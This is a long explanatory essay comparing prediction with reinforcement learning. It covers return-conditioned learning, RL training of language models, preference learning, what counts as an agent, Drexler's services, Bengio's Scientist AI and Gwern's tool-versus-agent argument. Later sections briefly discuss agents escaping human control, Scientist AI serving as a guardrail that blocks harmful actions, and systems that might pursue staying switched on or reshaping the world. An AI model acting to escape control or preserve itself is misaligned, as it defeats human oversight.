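| S | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5 |

If we ask a predictor which action goes with a return of 10, it predicts G, because all 50 records with that return used G. But G is worth only 1 on average. The prediction correctly describes the data, and a million more records would not change it.

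The same data lead to the right choice if we use them to predict the return for each action, taking the table row by row. Özkural's construction and AIQI both do this, then compare 1 with 5 and choose S. Conditioning on success uses the table column by column and never compares the actions' predicted returns. Özkural is right that taking the maximum is easy, but without that step even a perfect predictor can choose the worse action.

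Control as inference has the same problem if we apply it unmodified. We first subtract 10 from every reward, so that G gives 0 or −10 and S gives −5. The chance of success is then about 0.1 for G and 0.0067 for S, so assuming success gives a 94 percent probability of choosing G. This happens because the assumption also raises the chance of winning with G from 10 percent to almost 100 percent, as though the agent could control whether G wins.

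Levine's tutorial discusses this optimism and a remedy, which is to keep the environment's true probabilities fixed and look for the policy that maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. In the example, this lowers G's probability to about 2 percent. But it also turns the problem back into optimization, which conditioning on success seemed to avoid.

Could the user simply ask for a return of 5? In this example that works, but the user has to know that 5 is the best average available, and finding that out is a large part of the problem. It doesn't always work either. Paster and colleagues give an example with three equally common actions. A safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles also pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Two thirds of the records with a return of 1 come from the safe action and one third from that gamble. A learner asked for a return of 1 copies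 both in those proportions, and earns

(2/3 · 1) − (1/3 · 2.5) ≈ −0.17

on average, although it could have had 1 every time.

Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a goal that sometimes occurs in the records. Under these assumptions, a learner of this kind can reach the goal reliably if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 10 fails this condition because G wins one time in ten overall but every time in the records that returned 10. A goal such as "use action S" meets the condition because it depends only on what the agent does.

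In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) reached a compatible conclusion, showing that return-conditioned methods need stronger assumptions than methods that work out action values step by step. Their guarantee for return-conditioned methods requires an environment with almost no randomness, records that include the requested return, and a suitable request.

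The requirement about the records can cause problems even when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose a journey has two legs that meet in the same town, and each leg earns 1 if the traveller takes the fast road and 0 otherwise. Some records combine a fast first leg with a slow second one, and the rest do the reverse, so every record has a total of 1. A learner asked for a total of 2 has no example to copy. A learner that computes action values assigns the fast second road a value of 1 from the town, adds the 1 earned on the fast first road, and takes both fast roads.

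### Putting the average back

Paster and colleagues propose a repair called ESPER, which separates what the agent did from what luck did. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded episodes into groups, while another tries to use the groups to predict how the environment responds. The first network adjusts the groups until they no longer help with this, but it must still be possible to predict the agent's actions from them.
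2. A model learns the average return of each group.
3. An action predictor learns from the records as before, except that each episode now carries the average return of its group instead of its own return.

A good grouping would put all the records of action G in one group, with an average of 1, and all the records of action S in another, with an average of 5. No group would have an average of 10, so nobody could request 10, and a request for 5 would produce S.

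Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their gambling example, on the game Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes moves at random, and on the number puzzle 2048. They compared it with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which learns action values from records. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
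|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Each score is an average over only three training runs. In Connect Four, ESPER's lead over both rivals is large compared with the variation between runs. Its lead over conservative Q-learning in 2048 is much less certain, since the gap is 0.11 and the standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.09. Predicting actions can still be a good way to learn from records, because even the unmodified Decision Transformer beat conservative Q-learning in Connect Four.

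Despite its success, ESPER still requires a comparison of expected returns. Its second stage estimates the average return of each way of behaving, much as a value-based learner does for each action. The user, rather than the program, must then select the maximum by requesting the highest average return that the agent can achieve.

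## What do language models show about prediction and reinforcement?

Language models are the largest test so far of how much prediction can do by itself. Developers train a model to predict text before any RL begins, so researchers can compare the model before and after RL to study what the RL added.

### Training on text, then on rewards

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a text y gives π(y | x), the probability that the model would write y after the prompt.

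In the first stage, developers take a huge collection of text and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The result is a base model. This is the bus passenger's problem on a much larger scale, because the model has no influence on which text it receives.

The second stage uses tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. The model writes an attempt by sampling tokens from its own probabilities, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The base model is now a policy, and each token is an action. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this training method as the key driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

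The two stages are mathematically close. Prediction changes the parameters in the direction

average over texts y from the collection of [ ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change that raises the log probability of y fastest. RL tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y | x) · r(y) over all possible attempts y. Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the direction of fastest improvement is

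average over attempts y from the model itself of [ r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

This is the policy-gradient formula. It is the prediction update, except that the model wrote the texts and the reward weights each one. Popular methods such as GRPO first subtract the average reward of several attempts at the same problem, which gives failed attempts a negative weight.

A defender of induction could fairly say that both stages use the same learning mechanism. But the formula also shows that RL depends heavily on what the model can already do. Suppose only one possible attempt is correct, and the model writes it with probability p. The expected reward is then p, and the RL update is on average p times the update the model would get from predicting that solution in a textbook. RL therefore learns a tenth as fast when p is one in ten, and almost nothing when p is one in a million. A model that succeeds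 once in a hundred attempts will fail all of eight attempts 92 percent of the time. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so it makes no update when all eight fail.

### One attempt or many

Yue and colleagues tested whether RL gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. A model that can solve a problem only once in a hundred tries will usually fail on a single attempt, so they gave each model k attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the model solves the problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

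The two ways of scoring can rank models differently. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and RL changes these rates to 60 percent and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11 to 30 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva set of science and maths problems, the largest base model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

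The base models probably did not just guess the answers. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and at least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of them. The RL model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

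On one hard competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could solve. The base model also assigned a high probability to the RL model's solutions. As training went on, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but doesn't teach it new ones.

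Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Further training on prediction had therefore extended the range of problems the model could solve, which RL had not done. This seems to favor the induction-first view, though RL had helped to produce the stronger model, much as search produced the moves that AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict.

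Getting at least one correct answer in many attempts is also of limited practical use. An engineer who has no way to check answers can't pick the right one out of 256 and would be much better off with the RL model.

### Similar results without RL

If RL mostly concentrates a model on solutions that were already likely, it should be possible to do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the base model's probability for each whole text to a power α, mostly α = 4, and drew texts in proportion to the result.

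Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power differs from lowering a model's "temperature", which usually sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening leads to one text with probability 0.4, and the second leads to two texts with probability 0.3 each. With a power of four, sharpening only the choice of opening favours the second, since 0.6⁴ is about five times 0.4⁴. Sharpening whole texts favours the first, because 0.4⁴ is larger than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. The method therefore takes some account of where each token leads.

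Nobody can list all possible texts, so Karan and Du use an approximate procedure. The model writes a block of text. The procedure then picks a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. It repeats this several times before moving on to the next block. It uses no reward or checker.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, were:

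| Method | Competition maths | Short programs | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sharpening each token | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole texts | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

RL improved the maths score by 28.9 points. Sharpening whole texts gained 25.2 points without any training, and the crude token-by-token version gained 19.4. In programming, which the RL had not covered, sharpening whole texts did slightly better than RL. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, Karan and Du report that their method beat RL by 59.8 points in programming, partly because the RL run had lowered the model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 percent.

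This is strong evidence that much of what short RL runs achieve was already in the predictor. One limit is that the procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) describes the standard version as computationally intensive and slow to converge, and proposes rewriting mainly around the tokens where the model is most uncertain.

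The other limit is that sharpening helps only when likely solutions tend to be correct. Suppose a model writes a common wrong solution with probability 0.3 and the correct one with probability 0.1. Raising both to the fourth power makes the wrong solution 81 times as likely as the correct one, up from three times. A reward that only the correct solution earns would instead make that solution more likely. So the reward provides information that the base model's probabilities don't contain, even if that information makes little difference on many benchmark problems.

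### New abilities or sharper old ones?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* partly reverses Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems, with 20 passes through the set. Mostly early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number it could solve fell, which hid the gains.

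Their explanation is that training continues on problems the model already solves often enough. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Further updates on that problem can't improve the score for 256 attempts, but they still concentrate the model's output on a few solutions. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, average success on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent for one attempt, while success in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

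To test this, Chen and colleagues restricted training to problems on which all eight attempts had failed. On the difficult tests, the trained model then solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. The updates contained no correct solutions and only made the sampled wrong ones less likely, so the model apparently benefited from ruling things out, as a learner does when it remembers its failures at the lock.

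A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model on all four tests when each model had 256 attempts per problem. The biggest improvement was on the AIME 2025 competition, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On most tests, the method succeeded somewhat less often than ordinary RL in a single attempt. The experiments used one training set and models of about the same size.

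A problem that seems "unsolvable" after 256 failed attempts may be one the model can solve, but rarely. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If RL raises its success rate to one in a hundred, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, and the problem will seem to have become solvable. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

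*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a good reason to think that sharpening existing skills can produce new abilities. The probability of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 60 percent of the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 90 percent, it completes the 20-step solution about once in eight. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already take, but it can now solve problems that it couldn't solve before in any realistic number of attempts.

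Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to have settled the dispute in the other direction with a theorem. Liu treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it shares across problems. Strategy j starts with weight wⱼ, and after training for a time τ its weight is proportional to

wⱼ · e^(τ · fⱼ)

where fⱼ is the strategy's average success over all problems. RL shifts weight towards strategies that succeed more often. The weights must add up to one, so other strategies lose weight. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any gain in average success must make some problem harder.

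For example, suppose an algebraic strategy solves 80 percent of problems, a geometric one solves the rest, and the model uses each half the time. It succeeds on 50 percent of attempts. If RL trains the model to use algebra 90 percent of the time, that rate rises to 74 percent, but the model now solves the geometry problems in only one attempt in ten. Given five attempts at each problem, the original model solves about 97 percent and the trained one about 88 percent.

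The theorem explains well why the curves cross, but it does not show that RL can't extend a model's abilities. Liu assumes that how well each strategy works on each problem is fixed, so RL can change how often the model uses a strategy but not how well the model carries it out. This assumption rules out the kind of improvement that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes. Liu also shows that the trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, and that it can disappear even when each strategy is the best on some problem.

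*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model rarely solves. With few attempts per problem, the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it samples the right one. The losses would then be a failure of exploration, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that how updates are allocated matters.

On the present evidence, standard RL on a fixed set of problems mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and often makes its answers somewhat less varied. It can also help the model solve problems it couldn't before, especially when training concentrates on those it still fails. Researchers still disagree about how far this can go. Some think RL only needs more training to surpass the base model. Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they kept training on the same problems, but that is a poor test of longer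 training on a wider and harder set.

### Why not just raise the likelihood?

Developers also use RL where no program can check the answer, such as when training a model to write summaries that people like. They start from pairs of summaries in which a person has marked the better one. One method directly raises the model's probability of writing the preferred summaries relative to the rejected ones. The other trains a reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses RL to find a policy that the reward model scores highly.

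The second method should have no advantage. The reward model is trained on the same pairs, and the summaries the language model writes during RL contain no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods arrive at the same policy in the ideal case, where optimization is perfect and the classes of policies and reward models are equally expressive.

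In practice the second method works better. Swamy and colleagues compared the two using the same starting model, human data and optimizer. In the RL version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. This version won more comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge, and its lead of 10 to 12 points persisted as they varied the amount of preference data. It also improved a model that had already learned directly from the same human data.

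They then tested several explanations. Extra training steps did not account for the difference, and nearly tripling the number of prompts in the RL stage barely helped. The one explanation they did not rule out is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In the same way, they argue, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while producing a route requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A learner can therefore pick up the simple judge from limited data, then use RL to find behaviour that the judge rates highly.

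Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they asked for summaries of only two words, which made writing about as simple as judging, and the advantage of RL shrank to about one point at most. Second, they replaced the human-style preferences with a score that counts words shared with a reference summary. A judge that computes this score must contain the reference summaries, and anyone who has those can copy them to write a perfect answer. RL gave no improvement in this test.

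The experiments cover one task and fairly small models, but the two tests make the explanation much more convincing than one devised after the fact. The explanation also helps assess Özkural's claim that all of an agent's intelligence comes from induction. Here, learning from human data is ordinary prediction, since the reward model is a classifier. RL adds computation, playing the same role for summaries as working backwards did for the pile of matches.

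### What the base model has to supply

The policy-gradient formula showed that RL learns slowly from successes the model rarely has. One might hope to avoid this by exploring more cleverly. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that cleverness can save data but not computing time. They measure the quality of a base model by its coverage coefficient

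C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y

where π is the base model and π* is the best policy, allowing for a penalty on straying from the base model. If the best policy writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000. It is roughly the number of attempts the base model needs before it does something good by chance.

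A learner that explores deliberately can succeed with a number of reward checks that does not depend on C, which matters when each check takes an expert's time. But any learner that must draw its candidate responses from the model needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Foster and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of models, which includes language models where training changes only the last layer.

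Exploring one step at a time can sometimes help. A base model that moves at random opens the ten-step lock once in 1,024 attempts, so C is about 1,024. But it makes the right move at any single step half the time, so the corresponding ratio for one step is only 2. Under additional assumptions, the running time of an algorithm that explores step by step depends on this smaller ratio.

Without pretraining, reinforcement learning would have almost no correct answers to reward, because a random string of tokens almost never solves a maths problem. A model that chose at random among 50,000 tokens would write a particular 100-token solution about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. AlphaGo Zero did start from random play, but one player always wins a game of Go, so every game gave it something to learn from.

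Base models therefore seem almost indispensable for RL on reasoning tasks, at least with current methods. RL looks more replaceable on the tests where Karan and Du got most of its benefit by sampling. But we can't infer from either result which kind of learning is more fundamental, and still less from the fact that developers combine them. OpenAI, DeepSeek and others may use RL because it is cheaper than generating nine times as much text for every answer, even if sampling would work as well. They may pretrain on text because it is plentiful, even if some other source of experience could replace it.

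The published comparisons are also a limited guide to what RL can do in the strongest systems, because they use models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly single questions with short answers. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce the new abilities they did not find.

### Sutton's objection

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that language models are the wrong starting point for general AI because predicting text gives a system neither a goal nor a way to learn from the consequences of its actions. A base model learns to predict what a person would say next without observing the effects of saying anything itself.

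Patel's summary of the argument, in the episode notes on Podfriend, focuses on learning after deployment. According to the summary, language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will be enough, and researchers will need a new architecture that learns continually. An agent with that architecture won't need a separate training phase because it will learn as it goes, like people and other animals. In the interview, Patel defended the view that language models could be the foundation for this kind of learning.

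The objection is right about base models but less accurate about models that have been through RL. Those models learn from the results of their own attempts, and the reward gives them a goal in the sense RL researchers use. Foster and colleagues' results on coverage also support Patel's reply. A learner that starts from a good predictor needs far fewer attempts before it does anything worth reinforcing.

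The RL stage addresses only part of the objection. A checker can correct a false belief about algebra, but many questions have no checker. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* imagines replacing everything in the training data about the origin of life with plausible but wrong theories. The model would repeat them, and RL on maths problems would do little to correct them. Learning also usually ends when the developers release the model. A model that works out the combination of a lock during a conversation can use it later in that conversation, but its parameters do not change.

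Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton says on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. They both defend a "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

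Sutton's argument for continual learning is a good argument against freezing a model after training, but not against prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor updates the weights it gives its hypotheses after every bit and has no separate training phase. A defender of induction could accept everything Sutton says about continual learning and conclude that language models are poor inductive learners. The two sides would still disagree about where the data should come from, because a predictor that only observes still has the blind spots of passive learning, however often it updates.

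The objection about goals depends on whether intelligence must serve the system's own goals. Another comment on the same post cites John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The commenter adds that the goals need not belong to the intelligent system, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. If that is right, a model without goals of its own could still be intelligent, as long as someone else supplies them.

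## Does a generally intelligent system have to be an agent?

A servant who works only towards other people's goals still acts, so McCarthy's definition does not settle whether general AI needs an agent design. The question is hard partly because people use "agent design" to mean three different things.

Calling a system an agent sometimes means only that we can describe it as receiving inputs and choosing outputs. Every program is an agent in this sense, so a generally intelligent system must be one too, but knowing this doesn't help an engineer build a general AI.

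"Agent design" can also mean that a system has learned from the consequences of its actions, or that it pursues goals. Engineers who work with language models often use it to mean a predictor that runs in a loop with memory and tools. The surrounding software describes the situation to the model, carries out the action the model returns and reports the result. A base model in such a loop has tools but has never learned from the effects of its actions, whereas a program that taught itself backgammon has learned this way and may have no tools.

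If general intelligence means answering hard questions well, a system could probably have it without running the agent loop or ever having learned from consequences. If it also means getting things done in unfamiliar surroundings, something has to run the loop, and someone or something must have learned from consequences. That learner could be a person or another program, whose records were then used to train the system.

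### What makes a trained system an agent?

RL researchers call the systems they train agents, but few people would use the word for an image classifier. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends this distinction. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, in which a system acts if it has learned to respond selectively to some feature of its surroundings, as a bird does when it learns to peck at red pellets. A classifier also meets this condition, since it learns to answer "panda" to pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

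Butlin therefore adds a condition. The learning process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. Q-learning meets this condition. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s, and after each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

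In the earlier game, R gives a reward of 6 at once, while L gives nothing but leads to a choice where "up" gives 10. Suppose all estimates start at 0, γ is 1 and each update closes half the gap. When the learner first plays L and then up, the estimate for up rises to 5 and the estimate for L stays at 0. The next time, L leads to a choice now valued at 5, so L's estimate rises to 2.5. After the fourth such game, L's estimate reaches 6.9, which is more than R's 6, so the learner now chooses L for the reward it leads to later.

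A classifier can't learn anything like this. Its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training method would ignore the effect if there were one. Butlin's condition sorts other systems as follows:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program for Atari games | Yes | It learned which actions lead to later reward |
| The same program with learning switched off | Yes | Its choices still result from that learning |
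| Planner whose programmer supplied the rules | No | It has learned nothing |
| Supervised copy of a Q-learning program | No | Its training took no account of later effects |
| Base language model | No | Its predictions did not affect the text it received in training |

A language model trained with RL is harder to classify. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, and the reward depends on the whole attempt, so it seems to meet the condition for agency. But if we count the whole answer as one output, the training looks more like repeated choices among slot machines, where the player's choices don't change the machines. Butlin says learning to play slot machines is not enough for agency. Models that learned by using tools over many steps meet the condition either way, because each step changed the model's next input.

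The supervised copy matters most for general AI because it can make the same choice as the original in every situation and still not be an agent. So if we judge intelligence by what a system can do, no ability can require agency in Butlin's sense. At most, an ability might require that an agent played some part, at some point, in producing the training data.

A system can meet Butlin's definition however it works out what to do, because the definition covers only how the system came to behave as it does. RL researchers were already calling their programs agents in the mid-1990s, long before today's large networks, so the name is not evidence that such a network plans ahead or represents a goal. Strictly speaking, RL produces a policy, and two networks can have the same policy but compute it differently. In the game with 21 matches, one network might have memorized which piles lose, while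 another works backwards from the end each time.

RL may well make internal planning more likely, since it can reward long sequences of actions that nobody could have demonstrated. But a model trained only to predict text written by people who plan might also plan. If "agent" means a system that plans towards a goal internally, we have to examine the trained network to tell whether it is one. Butlin prefers to look at a system's history because neither an image classifier nor an Atari program does much reasoning when it chooses an output, so reasoning can't explain why only the Atari program seems to be an agent.

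### General intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general AI could consist of many services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. The most important service would be developing new ones. The system as a whole would be general because it could develop new abilities whenever somebody needed them.

He bases this on the assumption that advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks. AI research consists of such tasks, so AI will gradually automate and speed up that research too. Each improvement can then speed up the next without any single program rewriting its own code. Agents would be among the products of this process but would not drive it.

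Drexler uses translation to show that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals. A superhuman translator might know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, since all of them help with translation. But each job is only to turn one text into another, which requires no preferences about the future of the world. Drexler also separates learning from use. A developer of self-driving cars can pool the experience of millions of miles a day and train one new version for the whole fleet, so no individual car has to learn anything. In people, learning and acting aren't separate, and Drexler thinks this makes human learning a misleading model for AI.

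This is a convincing case against the idea that general AI must be one system pursuing one goal, but a weaker case against agent designs in general. Drexler's development services interpret requests, suggest designs, test them, monitor the results and make improvements. Together they act and learn from the consequences, even if no single part runs the whole cycle. He replies that a collection of agents need not behave like a single agent that maximizes utility. That is true, but it means his proposal distributes agency without removing it. He also accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and his services would include building them.

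Drexler expected little incentive to build general agents that transform themselves, because AI services would already provide the benefits expected of such agents. The industry has at least moved towards general agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on systems that plan and act across almost all human tasks. This is evidence against any forecast that companies would be content with bounded services, but not against the claim that general AI is possible without general agents.

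### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to reverse this trend because they think agents with superhuman abilities could escape human control. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting. It combines a world model that produces theories with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities.

The world model gives more weight to theories of cause and effect that are short and fit the data, much as operator induction does with operators. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions using these weights.

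Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. One is 10 bits long and gives a proposed action a 1 percent chance of causing harm. The other is 12 bits long and gives it a 40 percent chance. The longer theory gets a quarter of the shorter one's weight because it has two extra bits, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8 percent. A system that used only its best theory would report 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would block an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm were too high.

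Exact averaging would take far too long, so neural networks would approximate both parts. The world model could generate practice examples for the inference machine, limited only by the available computing power. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on one page of code but playing well takes a large network, which can train on games generated from the rules.

The design also separates what is true from what people write. If the data contain a sentence, the system records that somebody wrote it and treats its truth as one possible reason they did, alongside others such as the writer's motives. This partly answers the objection that a language model trained on false theories about the origin of life would repeat them, but it helps only if other data point to the truth.

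To keep Scientist AI from becoming an agent, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They believe the dangers they describe require all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could output only probabilities and would have no preference among outcomes. It would also start fresh with each question, so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next.

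There are reasons to doubt that this would work as described. The training methods had produced only fairly short theories in particular domains, and Bengio and colleagues say nobody has yet shown how to scale them up. Searching for theories also resembles RL more than the contrast with agents suggests. The network that proposes theories learns to produce them in proportion to a reward, and it can miss a good theory because it never tried one like it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the exploration problem in RL. In their design, the network explores only the space of theories, so its exploration can't directly affect anything outside the computer.

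Predictions can affect the world too. If a trusted system announced that a bank was likely to fail, depositors might withdraw their money and make it fail, while a reassuring forecast might keep it open. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so accuracy alone would not determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That excludes the answer's own influence, but the prediction may then be wrong once people see it.

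None of this shows that a general question-answerer is impossible. Scientist AI is close to what Solomonoff wanted from Alpha, his "Scientist's Assistant". In both, people decide what to ask, carry out the experiments and act on the results.

### Why tools might become agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would replace tools, which are systems that only provide information and leave the action to people. Gwern's reasons are that agents are more useful and, more surprisingly, more intelligent.

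The argument about usefulness relies on the limit that human approval places on speed. If approval takes half the time of each decision, making everything else infinitely fast can only double the speed. People may also stop improving the decisions. Gwern reports that by around 2007, human players in computer-assisted chess were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

This seems right for trading or driving. Drexler points out that in strategic decisions, speed matters less than in tactical ones, the stakes are higher, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. In any case, the need for human approval makes an adviser slower to use but doesn't reduce its intelligence.

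Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring.

Hutter's results on sequence prediction show how much those assumptions matter. AIXI has to learn that it faces a prediction problem, and Hutter could not prove that it learns nearly as fast as a Solomonoff predictor. So an agent that could match a tool in the long run may learn more slowly from the same data.

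The more interesting argument is that thinking and learning already involve many actions:

- While it computes an answer, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, what to look up in its memory and how long to continue.
- During training, a program can choose which examples to study and how large each adjustment should be.
- Before training, it can choose what data to gather and how to design the network.

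RL can in principle learn to make each of these choices better than a fixed rule would. Gwern concludes that "every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem".

The choices made during a computation give the least support to this conclusion. Transformers constantly choose which earlier words to attend to, and developers train this ability by minimizing ordinary prediction error. A base model therefore makes many such choices without being an agent on Butlin's definition. If attending to a word counts as acting, most modern tools are already agents, and the claim that agents will beat tools means little.

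The choices about training and design matter, but a separate program can make them. Gwern and Drexler both cite experiments in which RL discovered better network designs and learning rules. Gwern thinks they show that agency improves intelligence, while Drexler thinks they show that specialized tools can improve AI without a general agent. Both interpretations are reasonable, because an RL program did the designing but the finished network could be an ordinary classifier.

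Gwern's case for agents is strongest when it comes to choosing what data to gather, since a learner that cannot choose may need vastly more experience. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can design experiments using probabilities alone. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict a 50 percent chance of success in an experiment, the result won't help us decide between them. If one predicts 90 percent and the other 10, the result would provide, on average, about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to decide. A predictor can calculate how informative each experiment would be without having goals.

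But someone still has to run the experiment. A system that always chooses the most informative next step can also miss steps that reveal nothing by themselves, such as building an instrument for later use. If it looked ahead to such steps, it would be planning, even if its only aim was to learn.

Go programs illustrate the remaining disagreement. Gwern describes the network that learned from human games as a tool, and notes that the programs became superhuman only through self-play. Bengio and colleagues attribute this success to a perfect model of the game, which could generate unlimited practice. A program can practise safely inside an accurate model, so it does not have to act in the world to improve at Go. But outside games, somebody has to find the rules first, and passive records may not contain them.

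Gwern is probably right that a system free to choose its data and computations will learn better than one that is not. Choosing them requires a kind of agency directed at learning. It doesn't require goals such as making money or staying switched on, although it is hard to separate this agency from such goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system with the goal of making accurate predictions in the long run might try to make the world more predictable.

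### One model in two harnesses

Tests of language models on interactive games show how much the loop around a predictor can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, a new language model, scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. Both harnesses repeatedly show the model the game and carry out its moves. The Standard harness treats every company's models the same way and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the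 record when it becomes long.

The headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the full run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

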